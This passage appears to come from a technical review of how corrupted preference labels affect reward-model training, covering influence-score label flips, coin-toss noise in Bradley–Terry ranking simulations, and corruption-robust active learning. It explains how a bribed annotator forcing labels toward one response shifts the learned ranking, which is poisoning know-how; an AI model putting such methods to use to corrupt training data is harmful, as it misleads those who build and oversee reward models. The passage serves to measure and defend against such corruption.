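The flips moved accuracy in the direction the scores predicted. After the largest set of flips, the retrained model did better on short responses than the one trained on the original labels. The paper suggests that the flips also removed biases already present in the data. But accuracy on longer responses fell below the original model's, so the flips may have replaced a bias towards length with one towards brevity.

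The average accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two validation sets, is about 47% for the biased labels and 49% for the original ones. Both are slightly worse than guessing, which is puzzling, so the direction of the changes is easier to trust than their size.

This experiment flipped about 490 to 1,480 labels at a time, chosen by their scores, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate is for any single label. Min and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact influence values, because calculating those is infeasible for a language model. They approximated the inverse of the curvature matrix with a method called DataInf, and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For flattery, scores with and without compression correlated at 0.93. That checks the compression but not DataInf, because any error in DataInf would affect both sets of scores.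 DataInf's worst-case error also grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

### Replacing judgements with coin tosses

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested how many random answers a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model for comparative judgement can tolerate. Each simulation ranked ten items from 100 comparisons, with the selector choosing pairs as the results arrived. Each result was either drawn according to the items' true abilities or decided by a coin toss. They measured the share of the 45 possible pairs that the final ranking put in the wrong order.

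With an entropy selector and moderate noise in the honest judgements, the median was 4.4%, or two pairs out of 45, both when all the answers were honest and when coin tosses replaced 30% of them. It was 53% when every answer was random. The table shows how this tolerance of random answers depends on the noise and on whether the selector uses entropy or the separation between estimated abilities.

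| Noise in honest judgements | Selector | Random share tolerated for at most 10% of pairs wrong | Random share tolerated for at most 5% of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Entropy | 50% | 40% |
| Low | Separation | 50% | 30% |
| Moderate | Entropy | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate | Separation | 20% | 10% |
| High | Entropy | 20% | Target not reached |
| High | Separation | 0% | Target not reached |

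Coin tosses are a much weaker test than flips that all favour one side. Replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses changes the honest probability p* to

0.7p* + 0.15.

If coin tosses replace 30% of the answers, the probability that the first response wins a comparison changes from p* to 0.7p* + 0.15. This is above 1/2 whenever p* is, so with enough comparisons the same response still comes out ahead. If someone instead forces 30% of the answers in favour of the second response, the probability becomes 0.7p*, which is below 1/2 for any p* under 0.71. For a pair with p* = 0.7, the first response wins 64% of the time with coin tosses and 49% with forced labels. Collecting more labels at the same rates would make the correct order clearer with coin tosses, but the wrong order clearer with forced labels.

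Labels assigned by coin toss also cause errors that a ranking measure doesn't detect. They lower a win rate of 99% to 84%, which cuts the margin from 4.6 to 1.7. The two responses stay in the same order, but a reward model trained on such labels would badly underestimate the difference between them.

A team that wants to know how vulnerable it is to a bribed annotator should therefore run the same simulation with forced labels, adding more until the ranking or the selected response changes. Random answers are suitable for testing the effect of carelessness.

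### Flips that change later queries

Retraining on a fixed set of pairs can't detect the damage an early flip does by changing which pairs the selector chooses next. Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations include this effect because the selector keeps choosing pairs as random answers arrive, but they don't measure it separately.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, analyse the problem for classification. They warn that an adaptive learner can become confident in a wrong hypothesis, use it to choose which data to collect, and never recover, even if the corruption stops. A learner that sees every label avoids this problem if wrong labels become a steadily smaller share of the data.

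Chen and colleagues study a standard algorithm that keeps a set of candidate classifiers and asks for a label only when the remaining candidates disagree. It permanently discards candidates that make too many errors, so a few wrong labels can eliminate the best one. They prove that a more lenient discard rule prevents this if, at each checkpoint, the corruption so far amounts to no more than an eighth of the examples seen. Ten fully corrupted examples among the first 40 would break that condition, but the same ten at the end of a stream of 10,000 would not.

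They propose another algorithm for corruption at any point in the stream, which needs additional labels roughly in proportion to the total corruption. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient, so a team training a reward model can't simply adopt one. The team can instead measure the effect of flipped labels if it has a pool of labeled pairs or an existing reward model to supply labels.

The team runs the selector on this pool, then runs it again with one first-round label reversed. After the second run, the team restores the correct label and refits the model. Any remaining difference between the two models, beyond the usual variation between seeds, comes from the pairs the selector chose after the flip. Repeating this for near ties and lopsided pairs with the same margin variance would show whether flips on near ties do more damage through later queries, even when they don't move the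 fitted parameters any further than flips on lopsided pairs.
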